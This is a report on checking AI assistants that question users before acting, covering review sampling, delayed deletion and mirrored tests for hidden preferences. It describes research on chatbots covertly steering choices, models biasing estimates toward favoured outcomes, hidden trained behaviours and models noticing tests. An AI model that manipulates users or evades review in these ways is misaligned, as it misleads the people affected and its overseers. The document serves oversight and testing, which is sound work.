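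Sun and Yan tried the software on 1,182 recordings from a national survey, each covering one question. Human coders had heard at most one voice in 142 recordings, and the software flagged 111 of these, or 78%. It also flagged 323 of the 1,040 recordings where the coders had heard two people, often because of background noise or people talking over each other. It therefore agreed with the coders on 828 recordings, or 70%, although the article gives 78%. They call all 142 recordings falsified, but a missing voice could also mean the respondent sat too far from the microphone.

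The software could still save a lot of work as a first filter. Reviewers who listened only to the 434 flagged recordings would hear 37% of the total and find 78% of the recordings with a missing voice. The saving is smaller when faults are rare. If similar software caught 78% of faulty questions and wrongly flagged 31% of sound ones, and the assistant's fault rate was 1%, only about one flagged question in 40 would be faulty, compared with one in 100 in a random sample.

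The second part of the system, the comparison with a script, wouldn't work on questions that an AI composes freely, because they have no script. It would work for templates, where software could instantly confirm that the fixed parts were unchanged.

Measuring differences in meaning instead of wording wouldn't solve this. In a laboratory test with 34 practice recordings, Sun and Yan found that three measures based on words distinguished exact readings from small and large changes, but the one based on meaning didn't. That measure was old and fairly simple, so a current language model might do better, but it would still need a statement of what the question was supposed to mean.

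Software could compare each question with the command that the assistant then ran, which is in the log. If the assistant offered to archive 1,140 customers and its command deleted 1,200, software can spot both differences without knowing how the question should have read. This check would catch questions that misdescribed the action, but not leading or vague ones.

Another method is to look for signs of trouble in the conversation, such as long pauses, extra turns and people talking over each other. In *Applying Machine Learning to Survey Question Assessment*, Yan, Sun and Battalahalli (2024) extended the software to measure such signs. They ranked 20 questions on seven measures and flagged the worst five on each. The flagged questions included ten of the 11 that two experts had rated at least moderately difficult, but also about half of the nine easier ones. One false alarm was the last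 question of a 45-minute survey, which asked for final comments and so naturally drew long answers.

These measures work without a script but need repeated recordings of the same question. The researchers averaged each measure over about 24 recordings per question. *Using Machine Learning to Evaluate Questions in a Multilingual Survey* (Yan, Sun and Battalahalli, 2025), which tested the method in English and Spanish, used about 85 per question in each language. A generated question may occur only once, and a single long pause could just mean that the manager was doing something else. The company could instead average over similar questions, such as all those about archiving. It could also count how often managers reply "what do you mean?", take unusually long or ask for a record back.

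A language model could read the whole log and apply a rubric, but it would have the weaknesses described earlier for automated checkers. Rothschild and colleagues see promise in using AI to audit survey records, but only if the records are detailed enough and the AI supplements human oversight. In one of their invented examples of good disclosure, an AI holds 500 interviews and people fully review a random 10%. Those 50 interviews would give a fair picture of typical quality, but if ten of the 500 had a serious fault, the reviewers would have about a one in three chance of missing all ten.

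### How long a fault goes unnoticed

Suppose the assistant asks a manager 20 questions a day, 1% of them faulty, and a reviewer reads one of the 20 at random each day. The reviewer would take 100 working days, on average, to read a faulty one. By then the assistant would have asked about 2,000 questions, about 20 of them faulty.

The wait can easily be much longer than the 100-day average. There is a 37% chance that the reviewer will have read no faulty question after 100 days, and a 5% chance after 299 days, which is more than a working year. This is the same arithmetic as the 3/*n* limit for audits. If the reviewer recognises only three-quarters of the faults they read, the average wait rises to 133 days.

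Reading more questions shortens the delay, but it takes more time. The table assumes two minutes per question and a reviewer who recognises every fault:

| Questions reviewed per day | Reviewer's time per day | Average wait for the first fault | Faulty questions asked by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 minutes | 100 days | 20 |
| 2 | 4 minutes | 50 days | 10 |
| 5 | 10 minutes | 20 days | 4 |
| 20 | 40 minutes | 5 days | 1 |

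A company with 5,000 managers can learn about its question generator much faster, because the managers' questions all come from the same source. If reviewers read 100 of a day's 100,000 questions, which takes a little over three hours, they will find one faulty question a day on average. But 1,000 managers will have received a faulty question that day, and each of those questions had only a one in 1,000 chance of being reviewed. The developers can use the sample to improve future questions, but it will do almost nothing for the managers who have already answered a faulty one.

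Rare faults take longer to find, even in a large company. If an update makes the assistant stop accounting for subscriptions in one question in 1,000, reviewers who read 100 questions a day will find the first case after about ten days. By then, the assistant will have asked around 1,000 faulty questions.

These figures cover only faults that a reviewer can see in the log. To find out whether the manager misunderstood a question, the reviewer would have to phone and ask, and after 100 days the manager may well have forgotten.

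### Sampling by stakes

The company can use its reviewers' time better by having them read more of the questions that could do serious harm. Survey researchers do something similar. In the survey that Fee and colleagues studied, the laptops recorded only 12 questions, chosen partly because interviewers or respondents were likely to get them wrong.

One question in 50 concerns permanent deletion, so each manager gets about 100 a year. If 1% of these are faulty and the reviewer still picks one question a day at random, they will first see a faulty deletion question after about 20 years on average, when the assistant has asked about 20 of them. If the reviewer instead reads every deletion question, the first faulty one will still take about a year to occur, but they will see it when they read that day's log. Reading every deletion question takes 200 minutes a year, compared with 500 for one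 random question a day.

If a sample includes extra deletion questions, reviewers have to weight the results. A faulty question that had probability *π* of being selected for review counts as 1/*π* faulty questions in the whole log.

Say the reviewers read 200 of the day's 2,000 deletion questions and 200 of its 98,000 routine ones. The chance of selection is one in 10 for deletion questions and one in 490 for routine ones. The reviewers find 20 faulty deletion questions and four faulty routine ones:

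| | Faults found | Weight | Estimated faults in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 20 | 10 | 200 |
| Routine | 4 | 490 | 1,960 |
| Total | 24 | – | 2,160 |

The estimated fault rate is 2,160 out of 100,000, or about 2.2%, but the large weight on routine questions makes this estimate unstable. If the reviewers had found two faulty routine questions instead of four, the estimate would have been 1.2%, and with six it would have been 3.1%. The company can accept this if it mostly wants to find dangerous questions, but it would need a larger routine sample to track the overall rate from day to day.

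Some events deserve a review every time, such as a manager asking for a deleted record back, a checker approving a question only after two rewrites, or a manager taking less than a second to approve the deletion of 10,000 customers. Reviewers read all of these, so each fault they find among them gets a weight of 1. They still need a random sample of everything else, or they will find only the kinds of fault they already thought to look for.

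The sample should also include commands that no question authorised. If reviewers sample only from the questions, an assistant that starts deleting things without asking will appear to have improved, because there will be fewer questions to criticise. Commands that the manager can't undo are the most urgent to review.

### What a review can't undo

A reviewer who finds a bad deletion question after the records are gone can tell the manager what happened, but can't bring the records back. The company can avoid this by delaying permanent deletion. When the manager agrees to a deletion, the software could hide the records at once but keep them for a week, and a reviewer could read the question within two days. With 5,000 managers, this would take the same eight or nine full-time reviewers as checking every deletion question before the assistant asks it, but no manager would have to wait for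 the review. Reviewers could also see the manager's reply and the list of records, which don't exist when a reviewer checks a draft.

The delay is much less useful when reviewers read only a random sample. If they read one question in 20, they will never see 95% of the faulty deletion questions, however long the company keeps the records. Somebody in the accounts department might still notice during the extra week that an invoice is missing, but not if they only need it at the end of the year.

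For other actions, a later review would come too late. If the manager approves a message telling 1,140 customers that their accounts are closed, some will read it within minutes. The company can apologise, but the 60 with subscriptions may already have gone to a competitor. Actions like this need a check before the assistant asks the question, or at least before it acts on the answer.

Researchers can remove answers to faulty questions from a survey's results, but this can leave some groups underrepresented. Suppose the AI interviewer asked 400 of the 5,000 former customers "Was it too expensive?" instead of "What made you leave?", and most of the 400 were under 30. If the researchers drop these answers, they lose 8% of the sample and a much larger share of the young people in it. They could contact the 400 again and ask the neutral question, but some won't reply, and those who do will already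 have heard the interviewer suggest that price was the reason.

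## Can every question pass and the conversation still steer the person?

The checks and reviews described so far mostly judge questions one at a time. An assistant could pass all of them and still lead the manager to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. Suppose it asks these four questions about the customer database, in this order:

1. "The database takes nine seconds to open. Is that slowing your team down?"
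2. "Should I treat customers as inactive after two, three or five years without an order?"
3. "Do you want to go through the list of inactive customers, or is the total enough?"
4. "Should I delete their records permanently, move them to the archive or leave them where they are?"

Each question is clear, asks for one decision and gives no reason to prefer any of its options. Together, they lean towards deletion.

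### Selection, order and options

The assistant asked the manager about speed but not about invoices. It decided on its own that each customer's invoices would go with the customer's record, so the manager never thought about them. A reviewer who reads only the questions can't find this fault, but a log that links commands to questions would help.

An assistant also influences what a conversation covers by choosing what to ask about. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) analysed conversations donated by 300 ChatGPT users. GPT-4o labelled the turns, and in 18.3% of them the user went in a direction that ChatGPT had suggested. The share of conversations containing such a turn rose from 11% before GPT-4o's release in May 2024 to almost 50% afterwards. Many of the suggestions may have been useful, so these figures don't measure how often the AI misled people.

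The order of the questions matters too. By the fourth question, the manager has spent several minutes thinking about a slow database and inactive customers. If the assistant had begun with "Who still uses the old records?", the manager might have answered the same fourth question differently.

The three options in that question look complete, but the assistant could also remove the customers' names and addresses and keep their orders. A manager who doesn't know this is possible won't ask for it. Naming an option can itself influence people. Browsing data in *From Prompt to Purchase* (2026) suggest that AI assistants can move people towards brands they had shown no interest in, just by naming them.

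An assistant can also mention every option but describe some of them poorly. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,012 people chose an e-book from a large catalogue. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. When they told the chatbot to promote these books, 61.2% of people chose one. For another group, they told the chatbot to promote the books without being noticed. In that group, 40.7% chose a sponsored book and only 14.6% reported any bias.

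People were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot had attached warnings to the other books or described them flatly. The researchers compare this to "selective neglect". They didn't vary these techniques experimentally, so the link may not be causal. The chatbot was also following instructions to recommend books, and an assistant that asks questions may have no such instructions. But it could still neglect an option in the same way if it explained in detail how deletion speeds up the database and said only that archiving "is also possible".

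### An interview that changed the answers

Even an AI that isn't trying to promote anything may influence people's answers. Austin, Hohe and colleagues (2025), in *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys*, tested this with 2,243 American adults in December 2024. They asked about two policies: letting undocumented immigrants stay legally under certain conditions, and raising tariffs. They randomly assigned people to five groups:

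- One group answered only closed questions.
- Another answered each closed question and then a fixed "why?" question.
- A third answered each closed question and then talked to an AI interviewer.
- A fourth talked to the AI about each topic before answering the closed question.
- The last group only talked to the AI.

People who talked to the AI first were more supportive of letting immigrants stay, by 0.35 points on a seven-point scale. That is equivalent to about one person in three moving one point towards support. There was no such effect for tariffs.

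The AI may not have caused the shift. No group answered a fixed open question before the closed one, so explaining an opinion to anybody, or just typing it into a box, might have had the same effect. The group that talked first also read an extra sentence asking them to summarise their thoughts now that they had "thought it through".

Later in the survey, everyone except the AI-only group answered the closed questions a second time. The table compares two of the groups with the people who got no follow-up:

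| | Fixed "why?" | AI follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Extra people who changed their answer on immigration | 6 points | 13 points |
| Extra people who changed their answer on tariffs | 3 points | 8 points |
| Shift towards the ends of the scale, immigration | 0.057 | 0.064 |
| Shift towards the ends of the scale, tariffs | 0.024 | 0.045 |

The AI follow-up therefore unsettled more answers than the fixed question did, but it made opinions only slightly more extreme. The fixed question may have made opinions more extreme by a similar amount, but that effect could be due to chance.

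Faulty questions probably don't explain these changes. The researchers had told the AI not to ask leading questions. A language model checked the transcripts and flagged the AI for correcting people in about 6% of interviews and for pushing back against their opinions in about 5%. A closer look suggested that even these figures were too high. The AI broke some rule in about half of the interviews, but nearly always by asking two things at once.

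The paper is a preliminary draft, and no later version seems to have appeared. Ohio State University publicised the results in October 2025 in *AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions*.

Other experiments suggest that the effect depends on what the AI is trying to do. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), 266 people considered 50 controversial topics, most of them in conversation with a chatbot, and their opinions barely moved. The chatbot's position changed more. Chatbots that try to persuade people have larger effects. According to AEI's *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, about six minutes with a chatbot that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Similar experiments in Canada and Poland produced shifts of about 10 points.

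### Fifty extra deletions

Suppose half of all managers would choose deletion if the assistant were neutral, but its questions raise this to 55%. Over 1,000 decisions, about 550 managers will choose deletion instead of 500. About 500 of them would have chosen it anyway, so even a reviewer who reads every conversation can't tell which 50 the assistant swayed.

The effect can be much larger when one decision depends on several answers. If the assistant deletes records only after five separate yeses, and each has an independent 50% chance, about 3.1% of managers will say yes all five times. If each chance rises to 55%, about 5.0% will. Making each yes 10% more likely therefore makes the deletion about 61% more likely.

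Anyone who knew that the neutral figure was 500 could easily see that 550 was a problem, because chance alone would keep the total between about 469 and 531 in 95% of cases. But in real use nobody knows the neutral figure. A total of 550 could mean that 55% of managers really want the records deleted and the assistant is neutral, or that 60% want that and the assistant is pushing them towards keeping the records.

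Salvi and his co-authors knew the neutral figure because they chose the sponsored books at random. Those books were no better than the others on average, so without promotion people should have picked one about 20% of the time. When the chatbot hid its intent, they picked one 40.7% of the time, so about half of the people who chose a sponsored book would probably have picked a book that wasn't sponsored if there had been no promotion. A company usually can't get a neutral figure this way for the choice between deleting and archiving customer records, because one option may really be better than the other.

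Asking the managers whether they felt pressured is unlikely to help. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) used chatbots that argued for opposite decisions and found that moderates sometimes changed their minds. Its authors worry that people may mistake the chatbot's arguments for their own reasoning.

### The mirrored test

In a mirrored test, researchers run the same situations twice, reversing which option the AI has reason to prefer. They then compare the questions it asks in the two runs.

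Suppose the assistant's maker also stores the company's data. In one version, a file shows that the maker pays for every stored record, so it would gain from deletions. In the other, the file shows that the maker earns a fee for every stored record, so it would gain from keeping them. The manager's request, the other files and the price the manager's company pays are the same in both versions, so a neutral assistant should ask much the same questions in each.

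Researchers could compare:

- which options the assistant offers, and in what order
- how many drawbacks it mentions for each option
- which topics it raises before the main decision
- what it decides without asking.

The researchers could also show reviewers both versions of a conversation in random order and have them guess in which one the maker gains from deletion. They would first have to hide the details about fees. If the questions were equally neutral, reviewers would be right about half the time, and would be unlikely to get 168 or more of 300 pairs right by chance.

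If people answer the questions, the test can also measure the size of the push. Let *b* be the share of managers who would choose deletion without any push, and *d* the size of the push. When the AI prefers deletion, *b* + *d* choose it, and when the AI prefers keeping the records, *b* − *d* do. The difference is

(*b* + *d*) − (*b* − *d*) = 2*d*.

The unknown *b* cancels out, so the push is 5 points each way whether the shares choosing deletion in the two versions are 55% and 45% or 85% and 75%. The reversal doubles the gap to 10 points, so researchers need only about 390 answers per version to detect it, compared with about 1,560 for a 5-point gap in the earlier wording experiment. If the AI pushes harder in one direction than in the other, the gap is the sum of the two pushes.

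The closest published precedent tests an AI's answers rather than its questions. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of black spots on all living giraffes. In one version, the prompt said that the user would donate to a good cause if the estimate was above a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. The other version swapped the causes. Most models gave different estimates in the two versions.

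One run shows how small steps can add up. Claude Opus 4.6 had learned that an estimate below 40 million would benefit the good cause. According to a summary of its reasoning, it started at 54 million and moved to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million, mostly by lowering its guess of how many spots a giraffe has. At 48 million, it called the figure its honest answer regardless of the framing. A reviewer could defend any one of these guesses, and only the repeated changes in the same direction look suspicious.

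Betley and colleagues also found a bias in a more realistic situation. Claude models gave a lower probability that the "AI bubble" would burst when the user was thinking of investing in Anthropic, which makes Claude, than when the user was thinking of investing in OpenAI. GPT models showed no such bias, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google.

Other tests reverse the user's position instead of the AI's interest. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compared answers to 1,350 pairs of requests from opposite political sides. Four of the six models scored 94 to 97% for even-handedness, while GPT-5 scored 89% and Llama 4 66%. But each test covered only one reply to one short prompt, so it couldn't detect a bias that builds over a conversation.

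### What the mirrored test requires

Researchers first have to guess what the AI might prefer, which is hard if the AI won't reveal it. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports results from a benchmark of models that other researchers had trained to hide a particular behaviour. An automated investigator found the behaviour in only about 42 to 44% of cases, but in 83 to 91% when it had a tool that altered the model's internal workings. A company that rents its model from another company usually can't use such a tool.

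The preference can concern someone other than the AI's maker. In one trial from *Loyalty Capture* (2026), a company was $30,000 short of the income target for its chief executive's $250,000 bonus. The model worked out that ending a research programme would save $75,000 and secure the bonus. Models in this study sometimes openly presented the bonus as a business reason, without treating it as a conflict of interest. A company that looks only for hidden motives could therefore miss a bias like this. Researchers could test for it by changing who gets the bonus.

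They also need a detail that can be reversed without changing the right decision. If the manager's own company pays for storage, a change in the price is a good reason to ask different questions, so a difference between the versions wouldn't show bias.

One pair of conversations isn't enough, because a model's questions vary between runs even when nothing else changes. Betley and colleagues ran each prompt many times and compared the whole range of answers. For a conversation, someone also has to play the manager in every run. Simulated managers make many runs practical, but they may be too cooperative to show how strongly the questions would sway real ones.

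Finally, finding no difference doesn't prove that the assistant is neutral. It may have no preference between the two outcomes tested but a strong one between others. Or it may have a habit that the reversal doesn't affect. If it always lists deletion first, it will do so in both versions, and any effect on the manager will be part of *b*. Researchers would need a separate test to detect such a habit, such as randomising the order of the options.

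### Missing options and models that notice tests

Reviewers may not know the subject well enough to notice that an option is missing. Someone who has never heard of removing names from records while keeping the orders will think that "delete, archive or leave" covers everything. The mirrored test helps if the assistant offers the fourth option in only one version, because the reviewer can spot the difference without already knowing the option. The test won't reveal the option if both versions omit it.

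A company could ask a database specialist and an accountant to list the reasonable options before they see the assistant's questions, because reading the questions first might make the assistant's list seem complete. Doing this for every routine question would take too much time, but for permanent deletions one list could cover many similar cases. The specialists may miss options too, so the company shouldn't mark the assistant down for offering a sensible one that they forgot.

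The manager can also ask for a table that compares all the options. In *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), a request of about 30 tokens (words or parts of words) stopped 12 models from favouring sponsored products, except when the products were harmful. A table makes it easier to see when an assistant has described one option in more detail than another, but it can still leave an option out.

A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Betley and colleagues point out that recent reports on Claude models list awareness of evaluations among the exceptions to the models' generally high honesty.

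### Don't human advisers do the same?

Human advisers also decide what to mention, and they may have interests of their own. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) tests language models with a theory of biased advice that the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published in 1982. In their model, an adviser knows a fact, expressed as a number between 0 and 1, and the client wants to choose an action as close to that number as possible. The adviser would prefer an action that is higher by *b*, the adviser's bias. When *b* is zero, the adviser has no reason to hide anything, but the client can rely less on the advice as *b* grows.

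The comparison with human interviewers is also partly valid. In the experiment by Austin and colleagues, a fixed "why?" changed some answers without any AI. Every way of asking has some influence, so it would be unfair to reject an assistant just because its questions influence people. A company should compare the assistant with the consultant or colleague who would otherwise ask the questions.

But human advisers don't all lean the same way, so if 5,000 managers each had a different one, the advisers' pushes would largely cancel out, as random differences in wording do. A single assistant that pushed every manager 5 percentage points towards deletion would change about 250 decisions. Asking another copy of the assistant wouldn't give a manager an independent second opinion.

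Disclosure, a common remedy for conflicts of interest among human advisers, may not work well with AI. When Salvi and his co-authors warned people that the chatbot would promote some books and labelled those books "Sponsored", 55.5% still chose one, compared with 61.2% without the disclosure. The difference wasn't statistically significant.

On the other hand, an AI is much easier to test than a human adviser. A consultant who met the same manager twice, with the commission reversed, would remember the first meeting and probably guess the purpose of the second. A company can run its assistant through both versions hundreds of times, with no memory carried from one run to the next.
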